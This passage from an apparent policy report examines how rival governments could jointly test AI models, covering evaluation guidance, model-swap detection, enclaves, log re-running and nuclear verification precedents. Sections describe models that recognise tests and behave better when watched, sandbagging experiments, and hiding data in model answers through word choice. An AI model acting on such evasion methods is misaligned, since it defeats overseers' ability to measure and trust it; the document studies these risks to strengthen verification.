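These practices are unsurprising after the three exercises, and a Chinese institute could accept all of them, but the politics around the agreement would be harder to accept. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and says that the American centre takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence". Beijing would be more likely to adopt the same practices if they appeared in a document without the Network's name on it.

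The members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. Some institutes have since offered answers. The Canadian institute's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust the results. UK AISI says it would still withhold dangerous test material. France's institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

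In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science presented more detailed guidance at a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* (2026) builds on a draft from NIST (2026) about benchmark tests, and would have prevented much of the trouble in the pilot. It distinguishes between producing answers and marking them. The marking should be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. Evaluators should also keep full logs and record the model version, the company that ran it and the exact version of the code.

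The guidance recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts. Evaluators try out ideas on two to five questions, adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the set, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This stops them from tailoring the prompts to the scored questions, but it also makes the result less precise. If the final score on GSM8K came from a quarter of the questions, its standard error would double, from 0.5 to about 1 percentage point.

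The guidance's biggest gap for rivals is that it covers only automated tests with existing questions. It explicitly excludes agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. A pause agreement might require measuring how often an agent disobeys, which the guidance excludes both as a test of agents and as a test of behaviour. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results. UK AISI says the members will turn to agents next.

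### Which habits could work between rivals

Pre-registration, which means fixing the method in advance, is probably the most useful practice that rivals could borrow. As the Network defines it, evaluators write down, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start to set up the model. The pilot's participants had already raised the idea after they disagreed over GSM8K. They also wanted to agree in advance on how to report negative results.

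Two rivals testing an agent would have to register the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the temperature, the length limit and the exact marking rule. They would also have to agree on how to handle technical failures. Suppose an agent violates its instructions in 20 of 156 tasks and the environment crashes in another 30. The violation rate is 12.8% if every task counts and 15.9% if the crashed tasks are left out. With an agreed ceiling of 15%, the agent would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so the rivals would have to choose the rule before seeing the result.

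Using the same software would remove many of the differences that pre-registration might miss. In the third exercise, the testers used a version of Cybench that the American centre had written and published, even though the United States did not take part. This is an encouraging precedent because it suggests that countries can share code without a partnership. Chinese testers could download the same code, read every line and run it on their own machines. Both sides would still need to check that their copies were identical, for example by comparing cryptographic hashes.

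They could then rehearse on an open-weight model before testing anything important. Each institute would run the registered test on the same downloaded copy, and neither would go on until their scores agreed within a set margin. If that margin were two standard errors of the difference, it would be about 1.5 percentage points on GSM8K for scores near 96%. Singapore's first result would have failed this check against both the British and American results. Its corrected result would have passed, but the British and American results, 1.6 points apart, would have narrowly failed. A rehearsal gives both governments a chance to find mundane causes of disagreement while neither has a reason to lie. If their scores later differ on the real model, they can at least rule out the faults they have already fixed.

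Blind re-scoring would address bias in the scoring. Graders from both countries would score the same transcripts without knowing which model produced them or how anyone else scored them. Testing two models on 156 tasks each would produce 312 transcripts, which is manageable. If the graders disagreed on a fifth, about 62 would go to a referee.

The referee could come from a third country that both governments accept. Singapore has already done similar work. In both later exercises, it ran most of the language tests, wrote the instructions for graders and analysed the results. A referee between rivals would also need the authority to settle disagreements. The allies never needed this because they could leave a disagreement unresolved, as they did with SQuAD2.0. The referee could also keep the questions for the final score from both sides, so that neither could adjust its prompts to them.

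Open-ended debugging would be much harder to extend to rival states. In the pilot, the institutes examined Singapore's result because it looked too low, corrected it and stopped when the scores matched. That was sensible, but a government that wanted a low score for hacking could abuse the same approach by demanding corrections whenever the score was high and stopping once it fell. The remedy is to agree on limits to debugging before the test begins. The two sides could allow a fixed number of days for it, require the same checks on successes and failures, and let the referee decide what counts as a fault. Some real faults would then remain uncorrected, so the final result would be a little less accurate than one that allies could produce.

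Sharing full transcripts also depends on goodwill, since they can reveal dangerous techniques and the testers' best prompts. The two sides could probably exchange all the transcripts from tests of obedience. For hacking tests, the referee could inspect a random sample on the testers' premises. If one side had altered 15 out of 300 transcripts, a referee who drew 60 at random would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one altered transcript. The referee could then expose the change by comparing the transcript with a log that the testing machine had sealed during the run. This would protect against a tester who falsified the records, but not against a developer who had supplied a different model for testing.

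## Checking that the model tested is the model in use

A sealed log can prove what a model did during a test, but not that the developer supplied the same model it puts into use. In 2024 the American and British institutes trusted the developers to supply the right model.

US AISI and UK AISI explain how they adjusted prompts, ran tasks and calculated error bars, but in describing their methods they mention no independent check that the model they received was the one the developer later released. For Claude, they give the model's name in Anthropic's public interface and two different release dates, 10 and 22 October. They describe o1 both as an early version with faults and as a version that OpenAI released on 5 December. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) states only that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model".

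The institutes could easily have made a rough check by repeating some tests on the public product and comparing the scores. They did run the released Claude again a month later, through Amazon's cloud service, but as a comparison model for o1, not as a check on Anthropic. Since the institutes were testing to learn, nobody had much reason to ask for more.

### How a developer could cheat

A developer that needed to pass the tests could submit a better-behaved model than the one in use, such as an earlier version or a copy with extra training in obedience. It could also train the model in use on the tests it expected.

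Another method is to submit the right model but switch models behind the interface. Ordinary customers already worry about this, since they may pay for an expensive model and get answers from a cheap one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest company could do it. The company's software compares each prompt with known test questions, sends any that look like tests to the advertised model, and sends the rest to the cheap one. The company can also mix the two models at random, so that no single prompt reveals the switch.

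Under a pause agreement, a cheating developer would do the reverse, sending prompts that looked like an inspection to a model that complied with the agreement while its own staff used a stronger one. But a mismatch between the model tested and the model in use would not always prove bad faith, because companies also reroute prompts when one version of a model is overloaded.

Finally, the developer could keep its strongest model away from the inspected computers altogether.

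### What a failed attempt proves

A test can show that a model has an ability but can't rule that ability out. If a model breaks into a practice network once in 400 attempts, it can do so. If it fails all 400 times, the testers know only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that many attempts. Better prompts might have worked, or the model might have held back.

Claims about alignment are even harder to check, because they concern what a model will do in situations that nobody has tried. An agent that breaks its instructions in 1% of tasks would still get through 300 randomly chosen tasks without a violation about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 tasks without a violation. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day could break its instructions 100 times a day.

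Even 30,000 clean tasks would say little if the model behaved differently when it knew that someone was testing it.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure how well a model can do this, they show it transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and ask which are which. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) presents tools for doing this with current models and for checking whether the result depends on the choice of prompts and transcripts. Earlier work had shown that models can tell the two kinds of transcript apart better than chance, but not how far that finding applied to other models and tests.

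A second approach is to read a model's written reasoning during a test and count how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. A single run does not show how fast the rate rises in general, and the count excludes cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

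*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. Declining was honest, but under a pause agreement it would leave two governments without a result.

An agent's ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes how the agent behaves. For example, an agreement might allow agents to break their instructions in at most 2% of tasks, and an agent might do so in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its measured rate is 4% and it fails. If it recognises four-fifths, its measured rate is 1% and it passes, although its behaviour in ordinary use is the same.

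Mistaken recognition can be dangerous too, as when Mythos 5 took its real targets for simulated ones.

Sandbagging is harder to measure than disobedience, because testers would need to know how well the model could have done. *Propensities Please* (2026) avoids this problem by giving a model similar data-analysis questions with and without an added note. The note says that the question is part of the "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery", an invented test of dangerous abilities, and that models that score too high will undergo "sabotage-removal", which will damage their abilities. A model that does worse with the note has shown that it is willing to sandbag. This doesn't prove that it sandbagged on any real test, and a developer who knew the design could train the model to ignore such notes.

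Testers who have the weights can train the model further on the skill in question and see whether its score jumps. They can also alter its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work from 2025 in which doing so made a model behave more as it would in ordinary use. With a closed model, inspectors would do best to examine records of its real work, where there is no test to recognise, but they have to know which model produced those records.

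### Spotting a swap from the answers

An inspector who sees only a model's answers can sometimes tell that a different model produced them, but detecting a close variant of the same model is much harder. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely and are cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When asked about themselves, the models usually gave the correct family name, but fewer than 5% of their answers about their size or compression were reliable. A statistical comparison of answers also failed to detect the substitution when a compressed copy supplied only a fifth of the answers.

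*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, improves on this. The auditor runs the claimed model on their own computer and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest companies use different settings, which shift all the answers together, so the auditor corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that still look out of place.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, two open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters each. An audit took 200 requests, less than 16 cents in fees and a few minutes of computing. Its false-alarm rate was at most 7% at each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 set-ups.

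In one set-up, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The audit never detected the substitution when this version wrote 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when the share was 25%. This kind of substitute would be the most likely one under a pause agreement, because a developer would probably swap in a version slightly older or newer than the one it had submitted.

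The method also requires the weights of the claimed model. For a closed model, the inspectors would need the developer's cooperation, which would also make better checks possible.

### Committing to the weights

Some Chinese experts want such checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University called for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and for independent tests that do not expose the weights. Dong thinks it is a mistake to wait for political trust before building these systems. The proposal is one scholar's opinion, not Chinese policy, but it is close to what Western researchers have been designing.

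The simplest method is a cryptographic commitment. Before the test, the developer gives both governments a hash of the file containing the weights, much as testers could do with their secret tasks. The hash is far too short to reveal anything about the weights, but inspectors can later compare it with the hash of the file on the developer's servers.

The commitment should cover the product's standing instructions, classifiers and settings such as temperature as well as its weights, because any of these can change how it behaves. The version of o1 that was tested lacked some safeguards, so a complete commitment would have shown a difference from the released version even if the weights had been identical.

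Even the smallest routine update changes the hash, so the governments would have to decide whether every update needs a new test. Developers would delay useful fixes if it did, but exempting small updates would let a developer make a large change in many small steps.

A hash also cannot show which file produced a particular answer. A zero-knowledge proof can in principle show this, by confirming that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers in it, but the method is far too slow for now. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion parameters. A model takes one step for each token, so the proof for an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

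### Testing inside an enclave

An enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot look inside. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and as long as nobody else learns them, the chip can encrypt its work and sign statements about it. A signed statement about which model and code produced a result is called an attestation.

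Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that hides the model from the tester and the tests from the developer. It works as follows:

1. The enclave starts up with software that both sides have inspected, and signs a statement of what it has loaded.
2. The developer and the tester each check the statement.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the tester sends in the encrypted tests. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
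4. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single overall result.
5. It signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the record.

Later users can demand a signature with each answer to show that it comes from the model in the record. This would help guard against a swap after the test, provided the developer also runs its everyday service inside enclaves.

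Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, so a 2,000-token answer would take 18 minutes. The full-precision model on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU) produced 202 tokens per second and would take ten seconds. At their listed prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and 12 cents on the GPU, or about 48 times as much in the enclave. They state the overhead as 21.7, but that figure matches their price for the same kind of processor without an enclave.

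Most of the delay came from using general-purpose processors. Cai and colleagues ran another Llama model of the same size in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The enclave reduced the number of tokens processed per second by about 15% with a single request and by less than 3% with 64 requests at once, so speed is no longer a serious obstacle for a small model.

The largest models have to be spread over many GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reports that GPU enclaves did not yet support this, though Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would. The published trials therefore show that the idea works for models far smaller than those a pause agreement would cover.

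The secrecy also makes errors harder to find. If the enclave releases only one number, testers can't do the kind of debugging that corrected Singapore's GSM8K score, and they could mistake a crashed test environment for a harmless model. The two sides could let the enclave release a few transcripts or run an agreed program that searches for faults, but each additional output would reveal a little more about the model or the tests.

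Even with perfect software, both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The enclaves in these trials and designs come from Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. If Washington obtained the chips' secret numbers, it could forge a result or read a Chinese model's weights, and Beijing would be reckless to assume this could never happen. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several manufacturers' chips, so that each side can rely on the signature it trusts. This reduces the danger of a forged result but makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave exposes the model and the tests.

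### Re-running a sample of answers

Inspectors can also check the everyday service later. The developer records every prompt and answer, along with the settings and the random seed, a number that determines the computer's "random" choices, and commits to the records with hashes. The inspectors then pick some of these records at random, feed the same prompts to the committed model and see whether it gives the same answers.

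Suppose a laboratory has promised that all its answers come from the tested model, but 1% of them really come from a stronger one. If a fraction f of the answers comes from another model and the inspectors re-run n of them, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the logged answers came from the stronger model, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one, whether the log contains a hundred thousand answers or a billion. If only 0.1% did, 300 checks would catch one about 26% of the time. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would raise that to 96%.

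The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The log contains every answer, including those to the developer's own staff.
- The inspectors choose at random, and the developer cannot predict their choice or alter the log afterwards.
- The inspectors re-run the answers with the committed weights and the recorded settings.
- The committed model reproduces its own answers exactly, and the other model never gives the same answer.

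Exact reproduction often fails in practice. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, and the order can depend on the chip and on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

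Their own method tolerates such small differences. The checker runs the whole answer through its own copy of the model at once and finds which token the model would have chosen at each position with the same seed. In trials with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of the tokens matched. A 500-token answer from the correct model might therefore contain up to ten mismatches, so the checker measures how badly the tokens disagree instead of requiring a perfect match. This was enough to detect a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the basic method missed the smallest changes when the 30-billion-parameter model ran on mixed hardware.

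Karvonen and colleagues measured performance at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is low for a company checking its supplier. At that rate, the 300 answers in the example would produce about three false alarms, and about three other answers would have come from the stronger model. The inspectors would have perhaps six suspicious answers and no way to tell which were false alarms, and an accused government would say that all of them were rounding errors.

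The inspectors could re-run the suspicious answers on the same type of chip, with the same software and the same grouping of requests. The developer would have to record these conditions from the start, since nobody could reconstruct them later. According to Cankaya and colleagues, many systems already reproduce their answers bit for bit when these conditions match. They add that DeepSeek has published software that does this for its V4 model, apparently with little loss of speed. A Chinese company has already released part of what an inspection would need.

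### A jointly guarded site

Inspectors need a model's weights to re-run its answers, and no developer would send those to a rival. The inspectors could instead re-run the answers at a site that both governments guard, keeping the weights inside and releasing only an agreed verdict. Nuclear inspectors have developed information barriers on the same principle.

Such a site could also check how the developer made the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running short segments of a training run and comparing the results with saved copies of the model from before and after. This could expose an undeclared round of training on the tests, because the declared steps would not lead from one copy to the next. The paper rates the method's feasibility as medium, with a horizon of one to five years.

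The inspectors would still need evidence that the developer's records were complete. Cankaya and colleagues would put a device on every cable into and out of the developer's data centre. The devices would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the developer kept the data. When the inspectors picked a hash, the developer would have to send the matching data to the guarded site for a re-run. If it could not, the inspectors would know that data was missing.

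The design lets each side check the other's equipment without a chip that both trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables, so each side gets its own copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The developer can confirm that only hashes leave the building, and the inspectors can confirm that the device computed them correctly. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither controls the result.

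Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Nobody has yet tested the complete design, and they want security specialists to attack it first. The device works only if data has no other way out of the building, such as a hidden radio.

Their greatest concern is that a developer could hide messages in a model's ordinary answers by steering its choice between nearly equivalent words. They estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through even with re-running. A fully used data centre with 200,000 GPUs could send out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days.

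The guarded site itself would leak far less, because a joint test produces so little text. A test of 300,000 calls at 500 tokens each would produce 150 million tokens. Each token can carry at most about 17 bits, so the transcripts could hold no more than about 320 megabytes of hidden data, or 0.03% of a one-terabyte model. Theft of a disk from the site would be a greater risk to the developer.

### Models that nobody declares

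Each of these devices helps against particular kinds of cheating:

| What the developer does | What could expose it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a tamer model than the one it uses | A commitment, plus re-running answers from everyday use | Whether the log is complete |
| Sends some prompts to another model | Re-running a random sample | Rare swaps, and differences that look like rounding errors |
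| Trains the model on the expected tests | New tasks that an enclave keeps hidden; re-running parts of the training | Whether the new tasks resemble the old ones too closely |
| Trains the model to hide an ability | Further training by testers who can use the weights | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Keeps a stronger model at another site | None of these | Everything |

The last row, in which a stronger model runs in an undeclared data centre, is the most serious for a pause agreement. A commitment covers only the file that the developer hands over, an enclave tests only the model loaded into it, and re-running checks only the answers in the log. None of the stronger model's answers are in the log, so the fraction f is zero and inspectors have no chance of catching the swap, however many answers they re-run.

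Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared computers out of their design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification and covers accounting for computing power. Inspectors would have to know roughly how many advanced chips a country has and where they are. Even then, a developer could have finished a model before the agreement began and stored it. The file might fit on a few disks, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model.

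A joint test could at best show that a particular model met the agreed condition and was running on the inspected servers. For evidence that no stronger model existed, the two governments would have to rely on chip counts, intelligence services and laboratory staff willing to talk.

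## How rival states have measured together before

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited the size of their nuclear tests, but they didn't agree on how to check compliance until 1990. They reached that agreement partly through an experiment in which scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

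The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield, or energy release, above 150 kilotons, which is roughly the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The treaty's text (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) has each country check on the other by "national technical means". In practice this meant its own instruments, such as distant seismometers.

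The treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions went unratified for years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited*, the Carter administration thought they did not go far enough, while the Reagan administration thought nobody could verify them adequately. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) points out that both countries had nevertheless observed the treaties since 1977.

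Moscow argued that seismometers far from the test site could measure yields well enough. Washington replied that such estimates could be badly wrong because the strength of seismic waves depends on the local rock. An estimate 50% too high could make a legal test of 120 kilotons look like an illegal one of 180.

The Americans preferred a system called CORRTEX, described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests*. Technicians lower an electrical cable into the hole with the bomb or into another hole nearby. The explosion crushes the cable, and an instrument records how fast. The physicist F. K. Lamb explains that a larger explosion starts with a faster shock wave, so the speed gives an estimate of the yield. He notes that the method is more intrusive than seismic measurement because it brings foreign technicians close to a live bomb. The United States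 wanted to use it on every Soviet test above 50 kilotons, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Two explosions, measured by both sides

The two governments decided to test the methods together. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that Russians had told him the idea came from meetings between the two countries' scientific academies.

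The foreign ministers agreed on the terms in December 1987, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Each side could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, using either method. If a method proved accurate, the governments would write it into the treaties. They signed the detailed agreement for this Joint Verification Experiment in Moscow the following May.

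The first explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The second followed on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. Each side measured the shock wave of both explosions on site with its own equipment.

An American inventory of the experiment's records at the National Archives lists a satellite hole, an extra hole drilled near the one with the bomb. It also lists a Soviet string of pins, presumably for timing the shock wave, and an anti-intrusiveness device. The device's name suggests it kept the visitors' cables from picking up more about the bomb than its yield.

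The visitors still saw a great deal, though nobody had to look inside the test container to measure the yield. In Nevada, seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room, thirty miles from the bomb, according to Discover. At Semipalatinsk, American and Soviet specialists posed for a photograph beside the container before it went down the hole.

Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the Soviet explosion's yield at 113 kilotons from its seismic waves alone, which was within the agreed range. Their calibration curves came from earlier work and were not fitted to this explosion. The result was useful evidence for measuring yield from a distance, the method the Soviet Union had favoured, though it came from a single test.

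The experiment tested the instruments rather than either government's compliance with the limit. The White House said that day that it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). An American negotiator had predicted that if Moscow accepted it, the treaties could go to the Senate within six months (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The treaties were ratified on 11 December 1990, almost 27 months after the second explosion.

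The treaty's new verification protocol provides for data exchanges and for seismic monitoring of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). Each country could also send observers to the other's tests. In March 1992, the Americans hosted Russian scientists for a test called Junction, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

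Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes him and dates cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories to the experiment. Participants may tend to stress the friendships, but this contact continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

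### An instrument that answers only yes or no

The two sides could reveal the yields in 1988 without disclosing much new information, since they had already announced the range. The contents of a warhead were far too secret to share this way.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, worked together in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that plutonium from weapons programmes was in storage and never went back into weapons. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes it in *The Trilateral Initiative*.

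The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons, so neither government could let the inspectors learn how its warheads worked. The project's experts first looked for an instrument that could not detect anything secret, but found none that worked. They decided instead to put a sensitive instrument behind an information barrier, so that the instrument could measure everything but display only "pass" or "fail". A secure enclave does something similar for AI models.

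The instrument would check a closed container in three steps:

1. It measures gamma rays to establish whether the container holds plutonium.
2. It compares two forms of plutonium. The container passes if it holds at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons material does.
3. It counts neutrons and combines the count with the gamma-ray data to calculate the mass. The container passes if the mass is above a minimum agreed for that facility.

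Suppose the minimum is 2 kilograms and the container holds 3.7. The inspectors learn that it passed, but not by how much.

For this to work, the minimum has to stay fixed. If inspectors could change it before each reading, they could find the secret mass by repeatedly halving the range. From a range of 0 to 8 kilograms, ten readings would narrow the mass to a range about 8 grams wide. An AI test that revealed only pass or fail would have the same problem if testers could move the pass mark and the score were repeatable. Ten results would then locate the score to within about 0.1 percentage points.

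A pass did not prove that the container held part of a warhead. The experts had considered checking for real warheads, and even for particular models, but decided that this would risk revealing too many secrets. The inspectors also needed to check the instrument itself with unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike the secret objects.

By November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to a model verification agreement under the Trilateral Initiative, their joint project with the IAEA, and had largely settled how to begin at one storage site in each country. But the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that the initiative was part of, and the Putin government was less interested than its predecessor. A separate agreement on disposing of plutonium had already drawn attention away. In 2002 the partners declared the project a success and closed it, leaving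 each state to make its own agreement with the IAEA, which neither did.

The project's final report found no technical problem that would prevent inspections of this kind. But people who had worked on the system for six years wrote the report, and nobody had used the system for routine inspections, so some problems may have gone unnoticed. Still, politics seems to explain the failure much better than the instruments do. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement could still be useful.

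### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The United States and China also tried technical cooperation between their nuclear weapons laboratories, which is probably more relevant to AI. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces this cooperation to scientific visits in the late 1970s. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He brought home a Chinese request for help with permissive action links, the locks against unauthorised use that Washington had shared with Moscow. The Energy Department refused, citing the Nonproliferation Treaty. The refusal came after contact between the two countries, which conflicts with RAND's explanation that the locks were not shared with China because contact was lacking.

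In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites. Three of them worked on foreign intelligence, and the Chinese knew it. Such visitors learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to the American Foreign Service Association. When Chinese visitors asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994, the Energy Department turned them down.

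That July the State Department approved a formal exchange. Each side contributed its own equipment and expertise, and no American money went to China (Prindle, 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*). Officials from six US government bodies supervised the American scientists. Hecker had wanted a broader programme that began with basic science, but the State Department limited it to arms control and the protection of nuclear material.

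The most important joint project was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in June 1998 that showed Chinese officials how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans brought security sensors, an alarm display and accounting software.

In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint seismic experiment to analyse ground vibrations from mining in China and the United States, so that analysts would not confuse mine blasts with nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might help someone work out the yields of past explosions. Its caution seems reasonable, since the Americans had already used what they saw in the tunnels for that purpose, or soon would.

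The exchange ended because of a US congressional investigation. In July 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to examine whether two American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. In October it extended the inquiry to spying on the nuclear laboratories. Its report concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads, which China denied, according to the Arms Control Association. American agencies and Congress then discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the laboratories.

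The accusation was partly right. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and had probably used it to speed up its own work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also recommended weighing the value of scientific contacts before giving them up.

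There is much less evidence that the exchange leaked secrets. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a Lawrence Livermore paper, maintains that elaborate controls were in place from the start, though the laboratory had an obvious interest in saying so. The Stanford critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues also found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox committee's report, and Hecker writes that nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Close supervision may have protected the secrets, but it could not prevent a scandal about something else from harming the exchange.

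Attempts to revive the programme failed over the wording of a letter. A Chinese general wanted Washington to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial, but officials in the second Bush administration would accept "legal" and not "beneficial". American laboratories still kept working with Chinese civilian institutes, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they helped improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive material. This suggests that joint AI testing would be politically safer in a civilian institute with a narrow, practical task.

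Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged many of the visits, advised Hecker that as a scientist he could deal directly with the head of China's weapons laboratory, but as an official he would have to go through the military's science commission. CAISI's staff would presumably count as officials.

A joint AI test would also begin under suspicion. American agencies have already accused six Chinese firms of distillation, so a new scandal could easily end a well-supervised test that had nothing to do with it.

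### How an AI test compares

Bucknall and colleagues mention the 1988 experiment at the start of their study as an example of rivals managing a dangerous technology together. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call American-Soviet verification work "not completely analogous" but instructive. The table compares the three cases with a test of AI alignment.

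| Condition | 1988 experiment | Trilateral Initiative | US-China exchange | AI alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | One explosion at each side's site | One storage site in each country | Shared contributions, but no Chinese visit to Nevada | Difficult while the best American models are closed and many Chinese ones are open |
| Agreed unit | Kilotons | Isotope ratio and kilograms | Standard measures of nuclear material | None |
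| Bounded site | Two test sites | Guarded stores | One laboratory | Possible for the test, but copies can run elsewhere |
| Decision waiting for the result | Two signed treaties | None that bound either state | None | None so far |

The last row may explain why only the 1988 experiment led to regular inspections. Both governments knew what they would do if the instruments worked, whereas the Trilateral Initiative produced a system that nobody was obliged to use. But three cases are too few to settle this, and having a treaty awaiting ratification was clearly not enough by itself. The test ban treaty had been in that position since 1974, and there was little progress until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and relations improved. The other two projects failed after the political mood worsened.

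Reciprocity would be harder to arrange for AI than it was for nuclear tests in 1988. Washington and Moscow each had a test site and bombs of similar size, so each could let the other measure one explosion. The AI models available today are less alike, so a fair exchange might have to pair two closed models or start with open models from both countries.

A deeper problem is that tests of AI agents lack a common unit. A crushed cable and a distant seismometer work very differently, but both estimate the energy of the same explosion. If one gives 115 kilotons and the other 160, at least one of them is wrong, and scientists can look for the error. Two different tests of an agent's obedience don't measure a shared quantity like energy, so American and Chinese testers could get different rates and both be right, much as the American and British hacking scores for o1 differed without contradicting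 each other.

The two governments could agree on a collection of tasks and a unit, such as violations per 1,000 tasks. This would make their results comparable, but a developer could still lower its figure by training on similar tasks. A bomb maker has no equivalent way to make a 160-kiloton explosion register as 115 kilotons on a well-placed cable.

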